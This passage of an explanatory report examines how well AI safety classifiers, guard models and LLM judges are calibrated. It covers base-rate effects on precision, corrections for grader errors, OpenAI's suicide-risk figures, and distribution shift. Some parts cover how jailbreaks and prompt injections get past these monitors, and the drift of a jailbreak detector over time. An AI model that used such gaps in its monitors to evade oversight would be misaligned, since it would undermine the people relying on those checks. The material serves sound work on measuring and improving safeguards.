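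Disagreements of this size also occur between models trained on the same information. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) compared two models on 400 artificial data points. The models had nearly the same ECE (17% and 16%) and made the same yes-or-no predictions, but for one item, one model estimated a 9.3% risk and the other 40.0%. Neither model was well calibrated, but someone choosing between them on overall performance would have had no reason to prefer either number. They recommend that developers report how often competing models conflict, so that users can refer those cases to a human expert.

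### How well guard models are calibrated

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks and found none that was well calibrated overall. They consider an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% poor. For the six guards that can judge users' prompts, the average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Llama Guard. All nine can judge a chatbot's answers, and their average ECE on answers ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built for the HarmBench safety test. On jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get around a model's safety rules, the six prompt guards had ECEs between 34.9% and 69.3%.

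Six of the nine guards tended to be overconfident. The other three (MD-Judge and two versions of Aegis Guard) were also miscalibrated, but not overconfident. A reader therefore can't correct for miscalibration by mistrusting every high score.

Calibration also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, while WildGuard had 33.8% on OpenAI's and 6.3% on HarmBench's. All the HarmBench prompts are harmful, so a guard that confidently labels many of them "safe" will have a very high ECE. WildGuard had the best average for prompts, but any of the other five guards would have been better calibrated for a company whose traffic resembled OpenAI's set.

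Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured twelve existing guards on seven benchmarks and found average ECEs from 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 to 25.8% for a small version of Granite Guardian. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor, with an ECE of 12.7%. The difference was much larger on the logarithmic penalty that developers use in training, which punishes confident mistakes most. Llama Guard 4's penalty was 1.69, compared with 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. The largest version of Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its ECE was 13.8%.

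Lek and colleagues also built a guard that compares how well a text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe", instead of predicting a single word. Its average ECE of 8.75% was the lowest in the comparison by a small margin. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 9.5% in this study, but Liu and colleagues measured 16.1% for prompts and 24.0% for answers. The two studies used different mixes of benchmarks, which probably explains most of the difference. Because an ECE describes a classifier on a particular set of data, a buyer should ask which data was used.

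### Safety-Flag

Developers also use general-purpose language models as moderators and evaluators. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six of them, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks. Roughly half the items from each benchmark were harmful, so a model could not do well by flagging everything. The items included prompts, chatbot answers, descriptions of immoral acts and statements about minorities. Hu asked each model, in the same words, to choose (A) to flag the item or (B) not to, and to state its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu compared this stated confidence with the token confidence, which comes from the probabilities the model gave to the two letters.

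Hu ranked five of the six models, leaving out Qwen2.5-32B because it had run at different numerical precisions on different benchmarks. The table's last two columns show the share of wrong verdicts before and after removing the half of the items where the model's token confidence was lowest.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE, token confidence | ECE, stated confidence | Wrong verdicts, all items | Wrong verdicts, most confident half |
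|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.105 | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.086 | 21% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.166 | 26% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.040 | 32% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.189 | 46% | 33% |

OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five but missed more than half of the harmful items, which is unacceptable in a filter. Llama made the opposite error, flagging 85% of the harmless items. Hu also calculated the ECE separately for the harmful and the harmless items. For Llama, it was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, and for OLMo it was 0.310 and 0.063. OLMo's overall ECE of 0.127 is well below the average of its two figures, which suggests that overconfidence on harmful items and underconfidence on harmless ones partly cancelled out. Even a calibrated classifier normally has some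 ECE within each group, but 0.730 means that Llama assigned very high confidence to its false positives.

Stated confidence was better calibrated than token confidence for all six models. Karmakar and Chatterjee found the reverse on their hard ten-option test, where small models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by much more than their token confidence did. The tasks may explain the difference, since Hu's models had only two options and all but Llama, which was close to chance, got most items right. Neither kind of confidence is reliably better calibrated, so a developer has to test both on the task at hand.

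Token confidence was better for picking out the verdicts most likely to be wrong, which matters if a service sends doubtful items to human reviewers. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the items, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8%, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 14% to 4%. Setting aside a random half would have left the error rates about the same. For OLMo, a quarter of the remaining verdicts were still wrong, because its confidence was often high when it missed something. No human reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes they would have corrected. Few large services could have people review half of their items. With only a fifth set aside, Gemma's error rate fell to 13%, and Llama's fell only from 46% to 43%.

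Hu ran four guard models on six of the benchmarks. The guards flagged between 4% and 19% of the harmless items, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. Their ECEs were lower too, ranging from 0.076 to 0.178, compared with an average of 0.205. But ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed half of the harmful items. The training data for two of the guards also overlapped with the benchmarks, which may have improved their results.

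These results hold for one wording of the instruction. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", the share of immoral acts that OLMo missed in one benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, but the share of acceptable acts it flagged rose from 3% to 73%. A calibration check on a model like this would no longer apply after a small change to the prompt. The models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may be steadier. Outsiders can't repeat the whole test on many commercial models. For example, Hu could not calculate token confidence for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini because the company does not reveal the token probabilities.

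### Rescaling the scores

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the classifier, by converting its raw scores with a formula. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the logit z by a number T, the temperature, before computing the score:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 1.9 gives an original score of 0.87, which a temperature of 2 lowers to 0.72. The developer searches for the temperature that gives the lowest average logarithmic penalty on labelled items that were not in the training data. The search takes a fraction of a second because it involves only one number.

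Hu fitted one temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. A score of 0.87 would become 0.67 with OLMo's temperature and 0.55 with Llama's. The method reduced the expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral's fell from 0.198 to 0.035, while Llama's fell from 0.368 to 0.118, which is still poor.

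Temperature scaling changed no verdicts, because dividing a logit by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5. Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items, but with lower scores. Temperature scaling also keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not help a service choose which items to send to reviewers. Verdicts can change if the service uses a threshold other than 0.5 and does not adjust it. A service with a threshold of 0.8 would no longer flag the message whose score dropped from 0.87 to 0.72.

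Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only method of its type (a linear rescaling of the logits) that never changes a verdict. They also show that it works without access to the logits. For two classes, a score p becomes

new score = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With p = 0.87 and T = 2, this again gives 0.72. A customer who sees only a commercial service's scores can therefore rescale them, as long as the service doesn't round them too heavily. For example, a score rounded to 1 stays at 1 at any temperature.

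Temperature scaling can't repair every kind of error. In the example with 200 messages, the scores of 0.9 should be 0.6, which is closer to the middle, and the scores of 0.2 should be 0.1, which is further from it. No single temperature does both. Platt scaling adds a second number, b, that shifts all the logits up or down:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

With a = 0.73 and b = −1.19, the formula turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.1. The drawback is that some verdicts change, because any message with an original score between 0.5 and about 0.84 would fall below 0.5.

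Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the error. It sorts the labelled items by score and fits a staircase that can rise but never fall. The height of each step is the share of items on it that are harmful. In the example, the staircase would have one step at 0.1 and another at 0.6. A staircase with many steps can fit the noise in a small sample. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the simplest method, was often the best. On their 110-layer image network, it reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%.

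### The labelled data this needs

All three methods need correctly labeled items, and Guo and colleagues assume that these come from the same source as the items the classifier will later judge. Hu's test met this condition because both halves came from the same seven benchmarks. Liu and colleagues tested a mismatch by fitting temperatures on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applying them to other datasets. For Llama Guard, the average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. For MD-Judge, the ECE on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

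Using 100 labelled items from WildGuardMix reduced calibration error more than using the temperature from XSTest. On other WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard's ECE fell from 28.6% to 19.9% with these labels, but only to 26.0% with the XSTest temperature. Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 20.5% to 16.4% with the labels and barely changed with the XSTest temperature. Both guards remained far from calibrated, even with labels from the same collection as the test prompts.

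Temperature scaling with too few labels can make calibration worse. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier happens to get every item in the sample right, the best temperature is zero, which pushes every score to 0 or 1. They suggest not allowing temperatures below 1, so that the new scores can't be closer to 0 or 1 than the old ones.

Contextual calibration, which corrects for a guard's output on an empty message, needs no labels, but it is not a dependable substitute for methods that do. Liu and colleagues found that when guards classified prompts, it slightly lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. When guards classified answers, it raised the ECE of seven of the nine.

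To find out what its own high scores mean, an organisation can randomly select 100 items that recently scored around 0.9 and have people label them under its own rules without seeing the scores. If 60 are harmful, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. Labelling 400 items would halve that range. The organisation also needs a sample of low-scoring items to learn what low scores mean, and it won't have one if it reviews only flagged items.

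## Base rates: what one flag and a rate of flags mean

When people label recent items to check a classifier, the result holds only for traffic with a similar base rate of harm. If harmful messages become rarer, or another organisation uses the same classifier where they are rarer, a message that is flagged or scores 0.9 is less likely to be harmful. The drop is often large, even if the classifier works as well as before.

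### How often a flag is right

Suppose a platform runs a detector on 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the harmful messages. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of the 1,089 flags, 90 are right, which is a precision of about 8%.

Bayes' rule is the same calculation with rates in place of counts:

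precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The fraction divides the share of all messages that are both harmful and flagged by the share that are flagged, rightly or wrongly. Here the fraction is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 0.083.

The next table applies the same detector to 100,000 messages at five base rates.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
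|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

A vendor that tests this detector on a set of messages, half of them harmful, can truthfully report that 99% of its flags are right, but a customer who receives one harmful message in a thousand will find that 92% of the flags are wrong. Similarly, a teacher can trust a flag more in a class where one essay in ten is machine-written than in a class where one in a hundred is, even if the two flagged essays are identical.

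When harmful items are rare, improving sensitivity hardly raises precision. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of only 9% even if it caught every harmful message. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 47%. As a rough rule, most flags are wrong if the false-positive rate is higher than the base rate.

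A flag with a precision of 8% is still informative. Before the check, each message had a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A flag raises that chance about 83-fold, to 8%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.01% (10 of 98,911). Reviewers who read only the 1,089 flagged messages will find 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The detector is useful for deciding what to read first, but a platform that suspended the sender of every flagged message would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

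A second check can greatly raise the precision if its errors are unrelated to those of the first detector. Suppose the platform passes the 1,089 flagged messages to another detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors' errors are unrelated, the second flags 81 of the 90 harmful messages and about 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so 89% of the messages flagged twice are harmful. But two detectors with similar training data will often wrongly flag the same song lyrics and quoted threats. If the second detector flagged all 1,089 messages, the precision would stay at 8%.

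### Moving a score to a new base rate

Scores need the same adjustment as flags, and the calculation is easiest with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with a given score is harmful are the product of two numbers. One is the odds of the base rate. The other, called the likelihood ratio, shows how many times more often harmful items get that score than harmless items do. If only the base rate changes, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so

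new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

If a classifier is calibrated on data in which half the items are harmful, a score of 0.8 means the old odds of harm are 4, and the odds of the old base rate are 1. If 1 item in 100 is harmful in the new data, the odds of the new base rate are 1/99. The new odds of harm are then 4/99, and the probability is 4 / (4 + 99), or about 3.9%. In counts, the test data had one harmless item with this score for every four harmful ones. Harmless items are now 99 times as common relative to harmful ones, so the new data has 99 harmless items with this score for every four harmful ones.

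| Score, calibrated on half-harmful data | If 10% are harmful | If 1% are harmful | If 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Datasets that are half harmful and half harmless are common in this field. Perspective and Hu's benchmarks are two examples. The temperatures Hu fitted therefore produce scores that suit an even split but would be far too high on ordinary traffic.

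Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change in base rate, because it divides the logit, whereas the change adds a constant to it. If the harmful share falls from half to 1 in 100, the correction is to subtract about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) from every logit. Platt scaling can make that shift. The shift doesn't change the order of the scores, so a service can flag the same items by raising its threshold instead. A school that wants to act only on a probability of 0.8 or more, and believes that a tenth of its essays are machine-written, would need a threshold of about 0.97 if the scores were calibrated on essays of which half were machine-written.

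The same formula works for precision. The 88% precision that the European Commission gives for a grooming detector depends on how common grooming was in the messages used to calculate it. If grooming were a tenth as common on another platform, the odds that a flag is correct would fall from 7.3 to 0.73, and the precision would fall to about 42%.

The conversion still works if the proportion of harmful items changes, but only if harmful items get the same mix of scores as they did in the test set, and harmless items do too. This condition often fails because of how people build test sets. If the harmless half of a benchmark consists of recipes and travel questions, real traffic will contain harmless messages that look more harmful, such as scenes from crime novels and nurses' questions about overdoses. A larger share of harmless messages will then score 0.8, so the true probability that a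 message with that score is harmful will be lower than 3.9%. If the benchmark's harmless items were instead chosen because they were hard to tell from harmful ones, the true probability will be higher than 3.9%.

The user also has to know the new base rate, and often nobody does. The result should then be reported as a range. If between 0.1% and 1% of messages are harmful, a score of 0.8 means a probability of harm between 0.4% and 3.9%. That range is wide, but all of it is far below the 80% chance of harm that most people would infer from the score.

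### Why a flag rate is not a rate of harm

Counting a detector's flags can overstate the base rate. In the example with 100,000 messages, the detector flags 1,089, or 1.089%, which is about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

Flags come from both kinds of message, so on average

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

False flags raise the flag rate relative to the true rate, and missed items lower it. In the example, 999 false flags minus 10 misses leaves 989 extra flags per 100,000 messages, which is why the flag rate is 1.089% when the true rate is 0.1%. A larger sample would not fix this, because a hundred million messages from the same source would again give about 1.089%, only with a smaller margin of error.

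The two kinds of mistake cancel out at one true rate only:

true rate at which they cancel = false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + miss rate)

For this detector, that is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. The flag rate is too high if fewer than 9% of messages are harmful, and too low if more are. Most harms that people use detectors to find are much rarer than 9%, so raw flag rates will usually exaggerate them unless the detector makes very few false flags.

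False flags also hide changes in the number of harmful messages. Suppose the platform halves that number from 100 to 50. The detector now flags 45 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the total falls by only 4%, from 1,089 to about 1,045. A minister who saw only the totals would conclude that the platform's efforts had achieved almost nothing.

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, one can solve the equation for the true rate. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, so the result is

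true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the false flags the detector would produce if nothing were harmful, then scales up the rest to allow for misses. In the example, (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) is 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, the true rate.

The formula doesn't work if the sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because such a detector flags harmful and harmless items equally often and its flags contain no information. The formula can also give a negative rate if the flag rate is, by chance, lower than the false-positive rate. The usual practice is then to report zero. Even without the formula, a reader can compare the flag rate with the false-positive rate. If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags 1% of a collection, the collection may contain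 nothing harmful.

Correcting for grader errors can change the comparison between two models as well as each model's rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on deliberately difficult prompts, with language models as graders. For self-harm intent, the share of answers graded unsafe fell from 12.6% in August to 6.7% in October, a drop of about half. OpenAI does not give the graders' error rates. If they caught 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones (invented numbers), the true rates would be 8.9% and 2.0%, a drop of more than three quarters.

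### Correcting the grades of an LLM judge

In practice, nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly, so they must be estimated from items that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for LLM judges and how much uncertainty the estimation adds. In that paper, the judge marks answers as correct or incorrect, and "correct" takes the place of a flag. Sensitivity is then the share of right answers marked correct, and specificity is the share of wrong answers marked incorrect.

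The paper's main example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its false positives and false negatives cancel out when the model being judged has a true accuracy of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The judge overestimates the accuracy of models below that level and underestimates the accuracy of models above it, so weak and strong models appear closer together than they are.

The corrected estimate is uncertain because the judge graded a limited number of answers and because people labelled a limited number of cases. Both go into the 95% confidence interval, which extends on each side of the estimate by roughly

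1.96 × √[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + T² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

F is the share of answers that the judge marked correct, n is the number of answers it graded, and T is the corrected estimate. People labelled m₀ answers as wrong and m₁ as right. The full method also makes small adjustments for small samples. Grading more answers with the judge is easy but shrinks only the term with n, so once n is large, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on the human labels. The last division widens the interval more when the judge is poor. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the divisor is 0.6, which makes the interval two thirds wider.

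In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge has marked 30% of a very large number of answers correct, and people have labelled equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The paper reports that about 200 labelled cases then give an interval for the corrected accuracy narrower than 10 percentage points. Its printed formula gives a wider interval for the same 200 cases, from 0 to about 13%, and needs roughly 360 cases to get below 10 points. Either way, a few hundred labels are enough. The example also shows that raw accuracy can be misleading. The judge has a specificity of 0.7, meaning it marks 30% of wrong answers correct, so a model with a raw accuracy of 30% has a corrected accuracy of zero.

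Labels are more useful when the items to be labelled are chosen well. For this example, the paper's rule is to label about four times as many wrong answers as right ones, because the judge makes more mistakes on wrong answers and most of the answers are wrong. By the same reasoning, an organisation looking for a rare harm should label mostly harmless items, because it most needs to know the false-positive rate.

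The paper reports a test of the method on simulated data, with 1,000 graded answers, 200 labelled ones and 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true accuracies. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as it should. The usual interval, which treats the judge's marks as correct, almost never did, except at a few accuracies. Printing a small margin of error next to an uncorrected rate can therefore be worse than printing none.

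The method also worked, though less well, on real judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels, the correction brought the estimated win rates of six chatbots closer to the rates in the human votes, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The correction did not always improve the ranking of the six chatbots. Over 100 random choices of the labelled votes, the raw marks from the judge Gemini 3 Flash never put all six in the right order, while the corrected marks did so 37% of the time. For GPT-4.1, a better judge, the raw marks gave the right order 86% of the time and the corrected marks 46%. There were too few labels, so errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity distorted the ranking more than the judge's own mistakes did. When 40% of the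 votes served as labels, the correction helped again, giving the right order 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the raw marks. An official who receives a corrected league table should ask how many labels were used to correct it.

Since the correction needs human labels, an organisation could instead have people grade a random sample of the answers and report the rate they find. On Chatbot Arena, this would have been more precise than the correction for all seven judges that the paper compared, including Claude Opus 4.6. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the correction more precise. The judge must be more accurate when harms are rare. If 2% of a model's answers are unsafe and the judge catches 90% of them, the paper's condition for large samples implies that the correction is more precise than direct grading only when the judge wrongly flags fewer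 than about 1.4% of safe answers.

### Which changes the correction survives

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the true rate differs between the labelled cases and the new data. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the corrected estimate stayed unbiased when half the answers in the test set were right and the share of right answers in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. This is useful because people often build a labelled set with plenty of right and wrong answers to study a judge's mistakes, then use it for months on data with a different mix.

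Three other estimates were also wrong in the same test. The first is the share of right answers among the labelled cases. The second is the raw rate plus the average difference between human and machine marks in the labelled cases, which is the basic form of a popular method called prediction-powered inference. The third measures how often each of the judge's marks is right in the labelled cases and applies those shares to the new data. It fails because, by Bayes' rule, how often a mark is right depends on the base rate, which is also why precision doesn't carry over from one platform to another.

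The Rogan–Gladen correction works only if the judge marks the same share of right answers correct, and the same share of wrong answers incorrect, as when its error rates were measured. Lee and colleagues say these shares could change with the length of the answers, their style or the type of prompt. In the ChatGPT comparison, OpenAI had trained the October model to respond differently to people in distress, so the graders may well have made different mistakes on its answers than on the August model's. Error rates measured on the August answers would then give a wrong correction for October.

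If the cause of the change is known, the organisation can measure error rates separately for each group, such as short and long answers, then correct each group's rate and combine the results. This takes more labels, because each group needs its own. The paper also treats the human labels as correct. If the labellers disagree about what counts as harmful, the corrected rate will be at least as ambiguous as their definition.

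### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

The best-known rate of this kind comes from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025). The company estimated how many ChatGPT users and messages show signs of a mental health crisis.

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
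| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures have different definitions. The share of users is based on conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows can't be added together because some users appear in more than one.

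OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that might change materially, and warned that with such rare events, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the result. It explained in a footnote that a system must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If such a test caught every sick person and wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy people, about ten of every eleven people it flagged would be healthy.

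Most of the news coverage omitted the footnote and multiplied the rate by the number of users. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) applied 0.15% to 800 million weekly users and reported an estimated 1.2 million people. The technology newsletter Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* described users with "indicators of potential" intent as users who "express suicidal intent". The German site heise online's *ChatGPT* treated the share of users as a share of conversations and reported 1.2 million conversations, although one user can have several. The Atlanta television station WSB-TV used an older count of 700 million users and reported over 1,050,000 "episodes of severe mental distress".

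In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), about a woman who died by suicide, still applied the same 0.15%, this time to 900 million users, and got over 1.35 million people a week. NPR cautioned that this held only if the user count was accurate, but gave no such caution about the 0.15%. Its figure is almost 30% higher than WSB-TV's, entirely because the number of users is larger. Nobody had published a new measurement of the share. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a follow-up from May, reported that ChatGPT had become better at recognising risk that builds up over a conversation, but gave no new share of users.

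OpenAI has not published the error rates that determine how far off the 0.15% could be. The table shows the Rogan–Gladen corrected rate for several invented specificities, assuming that 0.15% is a raw flag rate and that the system catches 80% of the users it should flag.

| Specificity | Harmless users flagged | Corrected share of users | Out of 800 million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
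| 100% | none | 0.188% | 1.5 million | 100% |
| 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.125% | 1 million | 67% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.063% | 500,000 | 33% |
| 99.85% | 1 in 667 | zero | none | none |

Lowering the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point, from 99.95% to 99.85%, reduces the estimate from a million people to zero. The true number can't be zero, since suicidal thoughts are common and some of these conversations have become public. But a flag rate of 0.15% is, by itself, compatible with almost any number up to the headline figure, and with higher numbers too. If the system made no false flags and caught only half of the users in question, the true share would be 0.3%, or 2.4 million people.

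A specificity of 99.9% may be hard to reach for users. OpenAI does not explain how it got from messages or conversations to users. If one flagged message were enough to count a user, the chance of a mistake would grow with each message the user sent that week. A user who sent 50 harmless messages, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false flag, would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being counted by mistake, which corresponds to the 99.95% row of the table.

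OpenAI calls the 0.15% an estimate and may have corrected it for false flags and misses before publishing it. The post does not show whether OpenAI made this correction, and it does not give the system's sensitivity or specificity. If OpenAI did correct the figure, applying the formula again would be a mistake, and the table above would not describe the figure. The system card addendum of the same date does not show this either, because it contains only scores for ChatGPT's answers.

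Measuring the specificity well enough would take a lot of work. Among 20,000 users who show no signs of suicidal intent, a specificity of 99.9% means about 20 false flags, and 99.85% means about 30. Chance could easily move the smaller number up or down by nine, so even checking 20,000 users carefully would barely separate the two rows. Experts would also disagree on some of the labels. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in such conversations for OpenAI, a different task, agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

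OpenAI could give readers a more modest figure with much less work. Its staff could take a random sample of a few hundred flagged users, have experts read the conversations, and publish the share of flags that were right. Multiplying 0.15% by that share would give the proportion of all users whom the system had flagged correctly. If two thirds of the flags were right, that would be 0.1%, or 800,000 people out of 800 million. This would be a minimum, since it leaves out everyone the system missed, but OpenAI could defend it without guessing the specificity.

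Precision, the share of flags that are correct, matters even more when OpenAI acts on a single user. In May 2026 the company introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative if a user talks about self-harm in a worrying way. According to NPR, a small team of trained people reviews the situation before any alert goes out. If precision were 33%, as in the table, two of every three cases that reached the team would be false alarms, and without the review the friend or relative would receive those alerts too.

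## What happens to scores when the data change

A vendor's error rates and calibration curve describe how a classifier performed on one set of items. In use, the classifier scores other items, written later or for other purposes. Researchers call the difference between the two sets distribution shift. A classifier produces a number between 0 and 1 for any text, including text unlike any its developer tested, so a reader cannot tell from the score that the data have changed.

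### Base rates, inputs and rules

Sometimes only the base rate changes. During an election campaign, threats against politicians may become ten times as common on a platform while their wording stays the same. Anyone who knows the new base rate can then correct the detector's scores just by converting the odds.

The inputs can also change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. Over nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% because people kept inventing new jailbreaks. The team assumed that each prompt's correct label stayed the same and only the mix of prompts changed. The speed of the increase is approximate because they reconstructed part of the timeline by sampling jailbreaks according to users' votes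 on a website.

Finally, the meaning of "harmful" can change while the texts stay the same. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) gives the example of a rule that a company must delete personal data within 90 days. A guard model correctly flags a company that kept data for 400 days, but it still flags the case after the researchers replace the rule with an unrelated one or delete it. Some guards, such as Llama Guard 3, never receive the rule. Another guard receives it and cites the right clause more than 90% of the time, yet barely changes its verdict when a permissive clause replaces the strict one. Step-by-step reasoning did better in a test built for this purpose.

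LLM judges have a similar problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested them in five languages and found that they mostly apply their own boundary between safe and unsafe, even when the prompt gives a different policy. An organisation that rewrites its policy therefore can't assume that the scores will reflect the change. If a school starts to allow AI for correcting grammar, a detector of AI-written text will give a corrected essay the same percentage as before, although the essay no longer breaks a rule.

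### Why an old calibration curve misleads

A calibration curve shows what share of the items with each score were harmful when someone last checked. Suppose a developer checked 100 messages with a score of 0.6 and found that 60 were harmful, so the score matched the actual share. The table shows three invented changes to the data, each starting from this example.

| Situation | Harmful messages scored 0.6 | Harmless messages scored 0.6 | Share harmful |
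|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the check | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Harmless traffic grows tenfold | 60 | 400 | 13% |
| Nurses join and ask about overdoses | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| The platform decides to allow half of the harmful messages | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The old curve gives 60% in every row. In the third row, no message has changed its label, but a score of 0.6 now covers a different mix of messages. The developer can correct the second row with the odds conversion. The third row needs new labels, and in the fourth, people must also relabel the old items under the new rule.

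Thresholds can also become inaccurate when the data change. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), researchers calibrated the scores of image classifiers and set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless images. The thresholds flagged 5.1% of harmless images in a new sample from the same benchmark, but 19.5% in a different benchmark.

A perfect record on old data doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes an alert rule for AI agents that raised no false alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, which would suggest a true rate of false alerts below about 2%. On new legitimate tasks, the rule raised false alerts on 15 of 192 replies from one model (8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (36%).

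Rescaling with old data can make scores less well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested rescaling methods such as temperature scaling on image classifiers, using increasingly corrupted pictures. The methods helped with mild corruption, but their benefit shrank quickly as the corruption grew. Under severe corruption, some rescaled scores were less well calibrated than the originals.

### Three detectors with frozen thresholds

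Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied how changes in the data affect the confidence of prompt injection detectors. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a document or web page to divert an AI model from its task. Biswas tested three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. For each, he set a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a clean dataset, then kept it fixed.

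The paper's five shifts include the clean dataset itself and one that contains no attacks. The table gives the miss rates on the clean data and the other three shifts, along with the share of harmless documents each detector flagged.

| Detector | Missed: clean dataset | Missed: jailbreak prompts | Missed: harmful instructions in documents | Missed: hijacking instructions in documents | Harmless documents flagged |
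|---|---|---|---|---|---|
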